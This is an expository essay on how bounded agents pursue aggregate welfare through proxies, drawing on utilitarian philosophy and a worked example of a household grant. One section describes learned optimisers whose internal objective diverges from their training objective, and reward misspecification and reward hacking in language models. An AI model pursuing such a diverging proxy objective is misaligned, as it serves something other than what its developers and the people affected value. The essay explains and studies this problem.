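# Proxy objectives in bounded agents that aim at aggregate welfare

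## What the problem is, and the terms needed to state it

A proxy objective is a simpler quantity that an agent pursues in place of the objective it ought to serve. Schools raise test scores to improve education, and governments raise gross domestic product to improve welfare. Both examples come from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper on when such substitutions do harm. Aggregate welfare is the sum, weighted or not, of how well the lives of all affected individuals go. Utilitarian philosophers judge acts by that sum and economists use it to compare policies, but outside toy cases nobody can work out which available act makes it largest. An agent that tries to maximise aggregate welfare will therefore find it hard to avoid using a proxy. It is then unclear whether the agent still pursues welfare at all, and how much welfare is lost through the substitution.

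### Aggregate welfare and expected welfare

Write $u_i$ for how well the life of individual $i$ goes, and $w_i$ for the weight that this life receives. Aggregate welfare is then

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i .$$

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) calls this formula weighted utilitarian welfare. When every weight is 1, it becomes the simple sum that Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1789. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) treats Bentham's sum as one member of a family of functions, in which a single parameter sets how much extra a gain counts when it goes to someone badly off. Bentham's sum is the case where that parameter is zero.

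The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's welfare rather than combining it in some other way. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates it with an example. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and a coconut is the worst result for either and counts as zero. In one lottery, a coin toss gives both people the fruit they want or gives both a coconut. In the other, the toss decides which of them gets the wanted fruit while the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same even chance of the wanted fruit either way, so neither has reason to prefer one lottery. If what is equally good for each person is equally good overall, the two lotteries are equally good overall. Half the value of satisfying both people then equals half the value of satisfying Ann alone plus half the value of satisfying Bob alone,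 so the value of satisfying both is the sum of the values of satisfying each. Some critics reject the step from "equally good for each" to "equally good overall" when chance is involved. Others accept the theorem but doubt that its utility numbers, which come from rankings of lotteries, measure well-being.

Two disputes about the sum remain open. The first is how to compare welfare between people, which adding it up requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* points out that a person's choices reveal what that person prefers but not whether the preference is stronger than somebody else's. The second is whether to use total or average welfare. The two rank outcomes identically for a fixed population but can rank them differently when an act changes how many people exist.

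Acts rarely have certain results, so an agent needs a way to value a gamble. Expected welfare multiplies the welfare of each possible outcome $o$ by its probability under act $a$, and adds up the products:

$$E[W \mid a] = \sum_o p(o \mid a) \sum_i w_i u_i(o).$$

Whether an act is right can depend on whether we judge it by actual or expected welfare. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and a freak accident kills the teenager on the way. The purchase was wrong judged by what happened, but right judged by what Alice could expect.

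### One grant and two households

An allocator can give a grant of 1,000 to one of two households, one with an income of 1,000 and the other with an income of 10,000. Let each household's welfare be the natural logarithm of its income, and let the allocator weight both households' welfare equally. Giving the grant to the poorer household raises welfare by $\ln(2{,}000/1{,}000) = 0.69$, while giving it to the richer one raises welfare by $\ln(11{,}000/10{,}000) = 0.095$. The grant does about seven times as much good in the poorer household, so the allocator would have to weight the richer household's welfare more than seven times as heavily to prefer giving it the grant.

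The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. Each unit of a small addition to income is worth one divided by the income, so the first extra unit counts ten times as much at 1,000 as at 10,000. The ratio for the whole grant is lower because the grant doubles the smaller income. The logarithm belongs to a family of diminishing-returns functions that *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes as standard in development economics.

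Suppose the allocator instead uses total income as its proxy. The total is 12,000 whichever household receives the grant, so the allocator is indifferent between the two choices, even though one does seven times as much good as the other.

### Why an agent falls short of the maximum

To maximise expected welfare, an agent must know every act open to it, the probability of each outcome under each act, the effect of each outcome on everyone, and the weights. It must then calculate the double sum for every act and compare the results. This is quick with two households. With thirty households and a yes-or-no decision about each, there are just over a billion possible allocations, and with a hundred there are about $10^{30}$. If a grant affects only the household that gets it, the allocator can score households one at a time instead of comparing every allocation. That shortcut may fail if grants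 change local prices or wages.

A bounded agent has limited time, memory, information or planning depth, like a chess player with ten minutes on the clock. The economist Herbert Simon coined "bounded rationality" for the study of such agents (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). He contrasted them with an idealised economic agent that has complete information, perfect foresight and the means to solve any optimisation problem.

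Expected welfare deals with missing information, since the probabilities can be the agent's own, but not with the labour of calculation. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this with a bet on a remote digit of π. The digit is not uncertain in principle, so the standard theory requires the bettor to compute it, even when the computing costs more than the prize. Checking beliefs for consistency raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation that 140 logically independent beliefs yield about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ combinations, which a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check.

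Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that is certain to find the right move may take $10^{50}$ times too long to find it. They propose bounded optimality instead, a standard that an agent meets by running the best program its machine can run, rather than by always choosing the best act. Many utilitarians respond to the same problem by saying that their principle is a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and not a decision procedure, which is the steps an agent follows to choose.

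### Three kinds of proxy

Neth distinguishes proxies by how they depart from the true objective.

A *subset proxy* leaves out some features that matter to true welfare, usually because of limits on what can be measured. These are called unmentioned features. Suppose the tax register lists only the richer household, and the allocator maximises registered income. The poorer household's income is then an unmentioned feature, and the grant wrongly goes to the richer household.

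A *simplified formula* keeps the features but combines them more crudely. Neth's example is an agent that does not know the relative importance of two goods and simply adds them up. Total income is a proxy of this type, since it includes both households but drops the logarithm. A headcount of the poor is another. If the poverty line is 10,500, the grant reduces the headcount only if it goes to the richer household.

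A *correlated proxy* measures a different quantity that tends to move with the real one. The allocator might look at roofs, because poor households more often have thatch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines the term precisely, requiring a positive correlation between proxy and true reward across the situations and actions that some base policy (an ordinary way of behaving) produces. The definition doesn't guarantee that the correlation holds for behaviour unlike the base policy's, and a strong optimiser may well behave that differently.

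If roofs identify the poorer household four times in five, the stand-ins compare as follows.

| What the allocator maximises | Who gets the grant | Expected welfare gain | Shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare itself | poorer household | 0.693 | 0 |
| Roof-based guess at poverty | poorer household, with probability 0.8 | 0.574 | 0.120 |
| Total income | either, by coin toss | 0.394 | 0.299 |
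| Registered income only | richer household | 0.095 | 0.598 |
| Fewest households below 10,500 | richer household | 0.095 | 0.598 |

The last column is one version of proxy loss, the welfare lost by maximising the proxy. Neth calls it ideal proxy loss when the comparison is with the best feasible outcome, and actual proxy loss when the comparison is with the starting point. Every proxy here has a positive ideal loss and a negative actual loss, because it produces less welfare than the best feasible use of the grant but more than leaving the grant unspent. Anyone who argues that a proxy "does harm" therefore needs to specify which loss they mean.

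Engineers have reached a classification similar to Neth's. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards for learning systems into wrong scope, wrong weights and wrong concept. A city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways has the wrong scope, and may push congestion onto local streets. One that puts too little weight on carbon emissions has the wrong weights. One that measures average speed when it cares about commuting time has the wrong concept. The match is loose but close enough to suggest that neither list is arbitrary.

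Real allocators have less information for solving the household problem than the toy allocator does. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) studies cash transfers using surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76 percent of the world's extreme poor. A programme cannot observe what most households consume, so it relies on signs such as housing materials. Cutting extreme poverty to 1 percent in each country would cost an estimated $211 billion a year, four times what it would cost if programmes could observe consumption.

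The choice of objective mattered much less. The study defined welfare as the average logarithm of consumption, and compared transfer rules that maximise it with rules that minimise the poverty gap, the average shortfall below the poverty line. The poverty gap is a simplified proxy for welfare, since it gives no credit for gains above the line, but minimising it on the same budgets produced welfare only 1 percent lower. The households most likely to be poor were also those where extra money was likely to do the most good. The proxy would have done worse if the available data had been able to identify households just above the line. Its success therefore depended partly on the limits of the data, and may not carry over to an allocator with better information.

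### Objectives that training produces

In the cases so far, someone has chosen the proxy. A machine-learning system can also acquire one in training. Describing that case takes three more terms, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced under other names.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap usefully keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. A *learned optimiser* (the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser) is a trained system that itself carries out such a search. The *training objective*, or base objective, is the score the training process uses to select the system.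 The *internal objective*, or mesa-objective, is what the trained system itself optimises.

The standard example is human evolution. Natural selection corresponds to training, and its score is roughly the number of gene copies passed on. Humans are the learned optimisers because they plan. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they plan for things like pleasure, love and curiosity, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison as an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny.

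In a clearer example, a system earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical scores, so no one could tell from the training record which one the system learned. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, it may head competently for the red objects.

Many trained systems may not be optimisers. A network that has learned many rules of thumb but does no internal search has no internal objective. An observer can still describe it as if it were maximising something, but this doesn't show that it has an objective, because even a bottle cap can be described as maximising how well it behaves like a bottle cap.

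### Three gaps between welfare and what an agent achieves

Suppose a trained allocator hands the grant to the household with 10,000. The error could have arisen in three places.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what people value and the training objective. For example, designers who care about welfare might score a system on total income. Pan and colleagues describe a recommender system that should serve its users' well-being, but whose engineers reward watch-time because well-being is hard to measure. Language models have the same problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers train them on a reward assembled from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, and that reward is misspecified whenever its ranking of outputs differs from the one the developers actually want.

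The *training gap* is the gap between the training objective and the internal objective. In this example, the designers correctly scored the system on welfare, but they used records from a district where every poor household had a thatched roof. The system came to favour thatch, and it continued to do so when it was used in a district of thatched holiday cottages. The two objectives had to agree only on the training data, and theorists have offered several reasons why training might favour the simpler one.

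A trained system can also miss its training objective without having a rival objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) breaks the shortfall into three errors: the training algorithm stops before reaching the best solution, the data are a finite sample, and the model cannot represent the ideal function exactly. According to the paper, some authors call this shortfall "inner misalignment", a phrase usually associated with the training gap. This broad usage obscures the difference between pursuing an objective inaccurately and pursuing a different one. An image classifier that mislabels a few cats is inaccurate, but we need not suppose that mislabelling them is its objective.

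The *search gap* is the difference between the best available result by the internal objective and the result that limited search achieves. Suppose the allocator has exactly the right objective but only an hour to go through ten thousand files. It reads the first hundred and funds the neediest household among them. More time could help it find a needier household, but would not help an allocator that is looking for thatch instead of need.

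A proxy can sometimes narrow the search gap. The poverty study also trained transfer rules directly on the poverty rate, the share of people below the line, but rules trained on the poverty gap reduced that rate at somewhat lower cost. Minimising the rate required estimating the whole distribution of consumption among households with the same characteristics, a harder statistical problem that the algorithm handled less well. For the same reason, an agent that acts on a proxy may be serving its objective as well as it can.

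### The kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument addresses whether an agent that acts on a proxy can count as pursuing welfare. Formal models and proofs establish when a proxy must fail or a calculation must be infeasible, but they rest on assumptions that real agents may not satisfy. In experiments with small learning agents, researchers set the training objective and can observe the agent depart from it, though in environments far simpler than any in which welfare is at stake. Tests of large language models show how they choose between people's interests, but not what produces those choices. Researchers can also infer an objective from an agent's choices, but often several objectives fit. Finally, they can inspect a network for the objective itself, though the network may not contain one.

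## Arguments about whether a maximising principle can bind an agent that cannot compute it

Utilitarianism in its simplest form holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more aggregate welfare. Critics object that people almost never know which act that is, and that a principle nobody can apply gives no guidance. Some add that such a principle cannot impose a duty at all. If they are right, a bounded agent has no duty to maximise welfare, so its proxy does not stand in for one.

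### A doctor with too many options

One common response is to replace actual welfare with expected welfare, which an agent can supposedly work out from what it knows. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that this makes things worse. He starts with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that seems to favour the replacement. Dr Jill can give her patient John one of three treatments. Treatment B will cure him but cause uncomfortable side effects. One of A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill does not know which.

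| Prescription | Possible results | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | +100 or −100 | 0 |
| B | +75 for certain | +75 |
| C | +100 or −100 | 0 |
| Nothing | −50 for certain | −50 |

If actual results determine which act is right, Jill should prescribe whichever of A and C is the cure, and prescribing B is certainly wrong. Yet most of us would want her to prescribe B. B also has the highest expected value, and A's would be higher only if she were more than 87.5 percent sure that A was the cure. Telling her to choose the act most likely to be best would not lead her to B, because B has no chance of being best.

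Feldman then writes out the procedure Jill would have to follow. She lists her alternatives and every possible outcome of the first one. She writes down the value and probability of each outcome, multiplies each pair and adds up the products. Then she does the same for every other alternative and picks the one with the highest total.

A real doctor would fail at the first step, listing her options. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and Jill could prescribe any of them, alone or in combination. There are about 288 million possible pairs of drugs, even ignoring doses. If she considered only the few hundred most salient options, she would still have to list the outcomes of each. Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might go, so one prescription has at least thousands of outcomes and perhaps infinitely many.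 With a million options and a thousand outcomes for each, Jill would have to do a billion multiplications, which would take her about 32 years at one per second.

Jill has no opinion about most of these outcomes, so requiring only that the values and probabilities be her own opinions doesn't solve the problem. Feldman imagines an outcome in which John loses his aspirin, takes another painkiller, feels better in the morning and conceives a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has never considered how good that outcome would be or how likely it is.

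Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies proposed a more careful version for agents who are unsure of the objective chances. Let $c_i$ be the agent's confidence in hypothesis $i$ about the chances, and $p_i(o_j \mid a)$ the chance that this hypothesis gives to outcome $o_j$ if the agent does $a$. The agent should choose the act with the highest value of

$$K(a) = \sum_j \Big( \sum_i c_i \, p_i(o_j \mid a) \Big) V(a \,\&\, o_j).$$

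Oddie and Menzies consider maximising expected value a practical guide because it draws only on what is already in the agent's mind. Feldman compares this to telling people with no talent to carve a statue as beautiful as Michelangelo's *David*, on the grounds that they can easily find a chisel, a hammer and a block of stone. Savage's example of a person betting on a digit of π raises the same problem, because the person has all the information needed to work out the digit but has not done the calculation.

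Some defenders of expected utility concede most of this. J. J. C. Smart, a leading act utilitarian, wrote that where we lack precise methods we must use imprecise ones, and that we may sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman answers that anyone trying to maximise actual welfare can also guess or toss a penny. Expected welfare was meant to give agents something they could work out, and this defence gives up that advantage.

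Feldman also denies that maximising expected utility is what makes an agent blameless. A drunken doctor who gives up on the calculations and hands over the first bottle in the drawer deserves blame, even if that choice happens to maximise expected utility. A careful doctor is blameless if a burst of solar radiation makes the calculator malfunction and the doctor therefore fails to maximise it.

For Feldman, how an agent should decide depends on the case. It might ask an expert, follow conventional morality or, if little is at stake and there is hardly any evidence, flip a coin. He thinks calculation makes sense when there are few options, recorded success rates and enough time, but that such cases are rare.

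Feldman overstates how much calculation is needed. To choose between two drugs, Jill needs only the difference between their results, so she can ignore whatever would happen either way. Elizabeth Harman suggested to Feldman that people might sometimes see which option has the greatest expected utility without calculating it. He replied that this would take a mathematical savant. That is true for a long list of numbers, but less obviously true for an experienced doctor comparing two familiar treatments. Still, the doctor has to assume that the treatments differ only in ways she has thought of. The table of four prescriptions is already a proxy for her real problem, since it leaves out nearly everything her choice could affect.

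### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Feldman's argument concerns guidance and leaves open whether the maximising principle is true. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that the principle is false. Consequentialist theories judge acts by their consequences, and utilitarianism is the one that counts only welfare. The objective version of consequentialism says that you ought to do whichever available act will in fact have the best consequences. Howard-Snyder compares this to a demand that she beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov. Some sequence of moves would defeat him, and nothing stops her from playing it, but she cannot beat him because she doesn't know which sequence it is.

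Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Objective consequentialism says that you ought to produce the best consequences in every situation.
2. In some situations you cannot produce them.
3. You ought to do something only if you can do it.
4. So in some situations it is not true that you ought to produce the best consequences.
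5. So objective consequentialism is false.

Premise 2 depends on what "can" means. Howard-Snyder holds that you can do something only if trying would make success very likely. The tennis player Pete Sampras can ace most opponents, even though some of his serves miss. Someone who might beat Karpov at chess by a string of lucky guesses cannot beat him in this sense.

Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, makes two replies. First, he denies premise 2. Suppose a safe opens to the combination 448-961-5237, which you do not know. You can dial that number, and doing so would open the safe, so in one sense you can open it. In the same sense, you can produce the best consequences whenever they would follow from an act you would succeed in performing if you tried.

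Andrić rejects this reply because it implies that people have abilities they lack. You can type any sequence of letters, including the text of an article that explains how to cure AIDS. If that meant you could write the article, ordinary morality would surely require you to. It doesn't, and the natural explanation is that you can't write the article.

Carlson's second reply denies premise 1. He distinguishes a kind of act from a property of an act. The theory requires you to dial 448-961-5237, and dialling that number has the property of producing the best consequences. The theory need not also require an act of the kind "producing the best consequences". Howard-Snyder answered that if your duty is to do whatever has the property, you still don't know how to do it, and if your duty is just to dial this number, or to push this pawn, the theory becomes an enormous list of duties with nothing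 in common.

Andrić chooses the list and argues that the duties on it do have something in common. The maximising principle explains each of them by the fact that the act has better consequences than its alternatives. A statement of what makes acts obligatory is not itself a further obligation, so nobody has a duty to "do whatever is best" under that description. Premise 1 is then false, and the argument fails. However, Andrić thinks the theory ultimately fails because of a different problem, which is that agents do not know which act they ought to perform.

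Qizilbash (1999), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, also thinks that Howard-Snyder gives too little weight to a version of the theory that applies only to acts we can perform. That version escapes premise 1, but he argues that other considerations about "ought" and "can" discredit it and also create problems for a version based on the agent's beliefs. In his notes, he refers to James Griffin's work on human limits and to the idea that a theory that ignores human weakness is unlikely to supply a standard for human action.

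Andrić's answer to the Karpov argument seems logically correct, but the duty it defends gives an agent little guidance. An allocator with ten thousand files and an hour to read them can sign any of the ten thousand payment forms, so the best act is open to it. But it can find the right form only by luck. The maximising principle can therefore be true of the allocator's choice without helping the allocator make it.

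### A standard for acts and a method for choosing them

In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) defended the theory by arguing that its critics were confusing what later writers call the criterion of rightness with the decision procedure.

Bales considered several complaints. One is that a bystander who weighs the merits of saving a drowning man has in effect decided to let him drown. Another is that an agent faces an infinite regress, because choosing between acts A and B requires calculation, but calculating is also an act, so the agent must calculate whether to do that too, and so on. A third complaint, from Richard Brandt, concerns a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. He reasons that nearly everyone will comply, so heating his own room to 70°F will make him comfortable and do no harm. If everyone reasoned like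 this, the country could lose the war.

Bales thinks such arguments may show that estimating and comparing consequences is a bad way to decide, but not that something other than consequences makes acts right. He gives the example of a person in a burning building who starts calculating from Newton's laws whether a jump from the first floor would be fatal. The person would burn to death, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. Bales says the utilitarian standard is also useful indirectly, because we can use it to decide what to look for and to measure how well a rule of thumb works.

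The case against constant calculation is strong, and most consequentialists accept it. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, points out that agents may not know their options, the possible consequences, or the values and probabilities of those consequences, and that finding out can take more effort than it is worth. He gives the example of someone choosing between two cheap bicycles for the ride to work. Each day of research means an extra 45 minutes of walking, so sixty working days of it would add up to 45 hours, which probably matters far more than the difference between the bicycles. Agents also make mistakes in a hurry and tend to underestimate harms to others from acts that benefit themselves. And if everyone knew that everyone else would lie or steal whenever their calculations seemed to favour it, people would have to put much of their effort into protecting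 themselves.

The best procedure will probably consist largely of familiar rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking, along with special responsibilities to children and friends. Hooker adds an overriding rule that people should prevent disasters. These rules are proxies because an agent follows them in place of the welfare calculation that justifies them.

But an agent can follow such rules without caring about aggregate welfare. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes what more is needed. A *subjective consequentialist* tries to work out, at every choice, which act would do the most good. A *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to living in the way that does the most good but has no special attachment to any method of deciding. Railton's example is Juan, who looks after his wife Linda because he loves her, not because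 he has compared her needs with everyone else's. Juan meets the counterfactual condition that he would try to live differently if he stopped thinking his way of life was morally defensible.

This also gives Railton an answer to the regress. An agent often does best not to ask how long to deliberate. It can instead develop standing dispositions to spend more time on decisions that look important and less on trivial ones, such as which shoelace to tie first. Deliberation is sometimes harmful. A tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentrating will lose concentration, and a timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will not ask.

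R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules and the feelings that go with them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose the rules and settle conflicts between them. Hare's imaginary *archangel* has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no bias, so it can reason critically about every case and needs no rules. His *prole* cannot think critically and can only follow rules acquired from others. Real people fall between these extremes and have to judge when to move from one level to the other.

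McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that intuitive rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed and that many situations have no ready-made rule. Agents would then have to turn to critical thinking very frequently, and would again face the difficulties that the rules were supposed to spare them. How much this matters depends on how often rules conflict and how demanding critical thinking is, both of which formal models of rule-following can take as inputs.

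The two levels can also interfere with each other. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, describes a view on which people should value honesty and friendship for their own sakes, and should feel guilty about setting them aside even when convinced that doing so would maximise welfare. He warns against treating the recommended rules as tips for finding the best act, like a shopper's rules about the colour and firmness of tomatoes. Strong attachment to the rules protects people from their own bad calculations, but it also weakens the link on which Railton relies, because someone who is attached enough to a rule may keep following it after good evidence shows that it does harm.

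### The objection to splitting standard from method

Hooker thinks it is a mistake to tell people to follow rules and then ignore those rules when judging whether their acts are right. Act consequentialism judges each act by its own consequences, but the decision procedure it recommends includes a rule against lying. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you did. No disaster threatens, so you follow the procedure and tell the truth. Your boss is annoyed, and the two of you get on less well. If a lie would have gone undetected and had slightly better consequences, act consequentialism implies that you acted wrongly by following the procedure it recommended. Hooker argues that using expected value reduces the number of these conflicts but does not eliminate them, since you may have had excellent reason to believe that the lie would be safe.

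Hooker thinks act consequentialism's usual account of blame makes the problem worse. Many act consequentialists say that we should blame someone exactly when blaming does the most good. An agent could then follow the recommended procedure, perform the right act, and still be someone we ought to blame. Hooker grants that this is not contradictory, but he calls it extremely counterintuitive.

The objection damages this account of blame more than it damages the distinction between wrongness and blameworthiness. We already draw that distinction in ordinary cases. If a doctor follows the best available protocol and the patient dies of an undetectable allergy, we can say the drug was the wrong one without thinking the doctor blameworthy. An act consequentialist can say the same of the honest employee, if following a good procedure counts as an excuse. Hooker mentions this reply but does not pursue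 it. The reply does require giving up the claim that blame is just another act to judge by its results.

Hooker's solution is rule consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose widespread internalisation would have the greatest expected value. The rules then determine which acts are right as well as how an agent should decide, so an honest answer that follows them is right even if a lie would have had better consequences. Critics reply that a theory concerned with good consequences is incoherent if it insists on a rule when breaking the rule would do more good. Hooker answers that one can accept rule consequentialism because it fits our considered moral judgements, without starting from a commitment to maximise the good.

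That answer may succeed as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't address the problem for an agent whose job is to maximise aggregate welfare. Under rule consequentialism, the agent doesn't treat the rule against lying as a proxy for welfare when it decides whether to lie, so it complies even where it knows that a lie would do slightly more good. Anyone who wants an agent to serve aggregate welfare act by act has to separate the standard for judging acts from the method for choosing them, and accept that the two will sometimes conflict.

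The separation also means that, if the standard is aggregate welfare, a proxy should be judged by the total welfare it loses rather than by how often it finds the best act. Hooker compares two decision procedures that each produce 1,000 acts. The first leads to 990 acts that maximise the good and 10 that are disastrous. The second never leads to the best act but always comes close. Counting best acts would give the first procedure 99 percent and the second zero. But if a near miss loses 1 unit of welfare and a disaster loses 1,000, the first procedure loses 10,000 units and the second loses 1,000.

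### Effects that nobody can foresee

The argument so far assumes that we can at least tell good rules from bad ones. James Lenman questions this in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Many acts affect who will be born, if only by changing when people meet or conceive. Those people also act and have descendants, so the consequences spread for as long as there are people. Lenman imagines an ancient bandit who spares a pregnant woman, when nobody could have known that one of her remote descendants would be Hitler. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and we have no idea whether the rest will be good or bad.

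The obvious reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Write $N_a$ for the foreseeable welfare from act $a$ and $L_a$ for the rest. The difference between two acts is then

$$E[W \mid a] - E[W \mid b] = (E[N_a] - E[N_b]) + (E[L_a] - E[L_b]).$$

If we have no more reason to expect distant benefits from $a$ than from $b$, the second bracket is zero and we can decide by the first alone.

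This reply makes a difference in the example of the grant to one of two households. Giving the 1,000 to the poorer household does 0.6 units more foreseeable good than giving it to the richer one. Suppose that the long-run effects of each choice are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 units. The probability that giving to the poorer household turns out better is then only about 50.02 percent, though its advantage in expected welfare is still 0.6 units. The allocator can therefore easily identify the right choice if rightness depends on expected results, but can barely do better than a coin toss if it depends on actual results.

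In response, Lenman doubts that ignorance entitles us to treat the unknown effects as evenly balanced, and he thinks that even if it did, the foreseeable effects would give us only a very weak reason to act. He imagines someone planning the D-Day landings who has no idea which of two plans will go better, but knows that one of them will lead to a dog breaking its leg. The dog's leg is a reason to prefer the other plan, but it seems almost negligible beside everything else at stake. A defender of expected welfare can agree that this reason is weak and still hold that the planner should spare the dog if there is nothing else to go on.

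In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves identifies a harder kind of case, in which we have specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no good way of weighing them. The grant might keep a child in school, with benefits for generations. It might also change how many children the family has, which could be good or bad for everyone else. If reasonable estimates of the average long-run difference range from −5 to +5 units, and the evidence favours none of them, an advantage of 0.6 does not settle which choice has the higher expected welfare. The simple cancellation argument does not apply here because the evidence is not symmetrical.

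In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen defend the use of simple rules by agents that cannot compute what a maximising principle requires. They worry that agents that take the long run seriously might be unable to decide at all, or might have to spend unreasonable effort on ordinary decisions. Their solution distinguishes substantive rationality, which concerns the act chosen, from procedural rationality, which concerns how it is chosen. A heuristic that simplifies or ignores information about the distant future can be procedurally rational, even when nobody can say which act is best.

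The main difficulty is that the evidence for heuristics comes from their short-term effects. A rule such as "help the person in front of you" has a good record because people have seen its effects over the following days or years. They did not see what happened over the following thousand years, and even if they had, they could not have separated the rule's effects from everything else. The record therefore supports a correlation between the rule and near-term welfare, but it is weak evidence about total welfare if most of the welfare at stake lies in the distant future. Correlated proxies in general have this weakness.

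A defender can answer that no rival has a track record either. Elaborate forecasts of the far future have none, and they take more work to produce. So the heuristic may well be the most reasonable thing to use. Thorstad and Mogensen's distinction supports this as a claim about the quality of the agent's thinking, but it does not show that following the heuristic raises aggregate welfare over the long run.

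### What it takes to pursue welfare through a proxy

Railton's condition suggests a modest sense in which a bounded agent can pursue aggregate welfare. The agent acts on a proxy because it believes the proxy serves welfare, and it would change the proxy if it learned otherwise. If pursuing welfare instead meant reliably choosing the act that produces the most of it, no bounded agent would qualify outside toy cases. A requirement to calculate expected welfare before each act would often make the agent do less good.

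An allocator can pursue welfare by following a rule, without thinking about welfare in each case, if its concern for welfare controls whether it keeps the rule. Two allocators might both give grants to households with thatched roofs, then learn that the thatched houses in the next district are holiday cottages. The first looks for another sign of poverty, and the second goes on funding thatch. Their earlier decisions may be identical, but only the first was using thatch to pursue welfare.

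Hare's prole fails this test, however good its rules are. The people who chose the rules may have been pursuing welfare, but the prole only carries out their policy. Most cases are less clear, because willingness to revise comes in degrees. An honest person who would lie to prevent a death but not to prevent a moderate loss still responds to welfare, though only when a lot of it is at stake. Revising rules for the slightest reason would be no better, since it would bring back the errors and biases that rules were meant to prevent.

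A harder problem is that the agent has to check its proxy against some other measure, which will usually be a proxy too. The first allocator might check its roof rule against a survey of what households consume. Consumption is not welfare, so we can ask whether the allocator would also stop relying on the survey if it learned that the survey missed something important. If we keep asking this about each further measure, we eventually reach one that the agent could never get the evidence to check. For effects a thousand years away, we reach that point almost at once, and in such cases an agent that cares about total welfare may never behave differently from one that cares only about welfare in the nearer future.

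We can make this sense of "pursuing" more precise by argument, but we can't establish by argument alone which agents meet the condition. That depends on what an agent would do in situations that have not arisen, and therefore on how the agent works. We also can't determine by argument alone how much welfare a given proxy loses, or how often an agent should check it. Checking more often catches bad rules sooner but uses up time that the rules were supposed to save.

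## Formal accounts of when to follow a rule and when to calculate

An agent that follows rules has to decide when to stop following a rule and start calculating. Formal models of this decision compare the welfare gained by thinking with the welfare lost by it. They also offer an answer to two old objections to utilitarian theories that rely on rules.

### Rule worship and collapse

The charge of *rule worship* comes from Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). Suppose a rule gives the best results in 99 percent of cases, and an agent has worked out, without bias or error, that the present case belongs to the other 1 percent. Smart thinks it would be superstitious to follow the rule anyway. He imagines a nautical almanac that gives a ship's correct position 99 percent of the time. Sailors with no time for a long calculation should use it. But it would be absurd for a sailor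 to do the calculation, find that it disagrees with the almanac, and still steer by the almanac.

Smart allows an exception for sailors who might have miscalculated, and this exception covers many cases. Suppose the almanac is wrong 1 percent of the time and a sailor's calculations are wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the almanac's errors. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the almanac is right about 84 percent of the time. The sailor should trust the calculation only if it is wrong less often than the almanac. An agent prone to error or bias will therefore seldom know that a good rule gives a worse result in a particular case.

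Adding exceptions to rules to avoid rule worship risks *collapse*. *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if a lie would do more good in some situation, "don't lie except in cases like this" has better results than "don't lie". After enough such exceptions, the rules require the same acts as case-by-case calculation and become pointless. Smart gives a shorter argument for the same result. If "do whatever has the best consequences" is itself one of the rules, it will conflict with any other rule that does worse in the case at hand. A theory that settles conflicts by consequences will then always require breaking the other rule.

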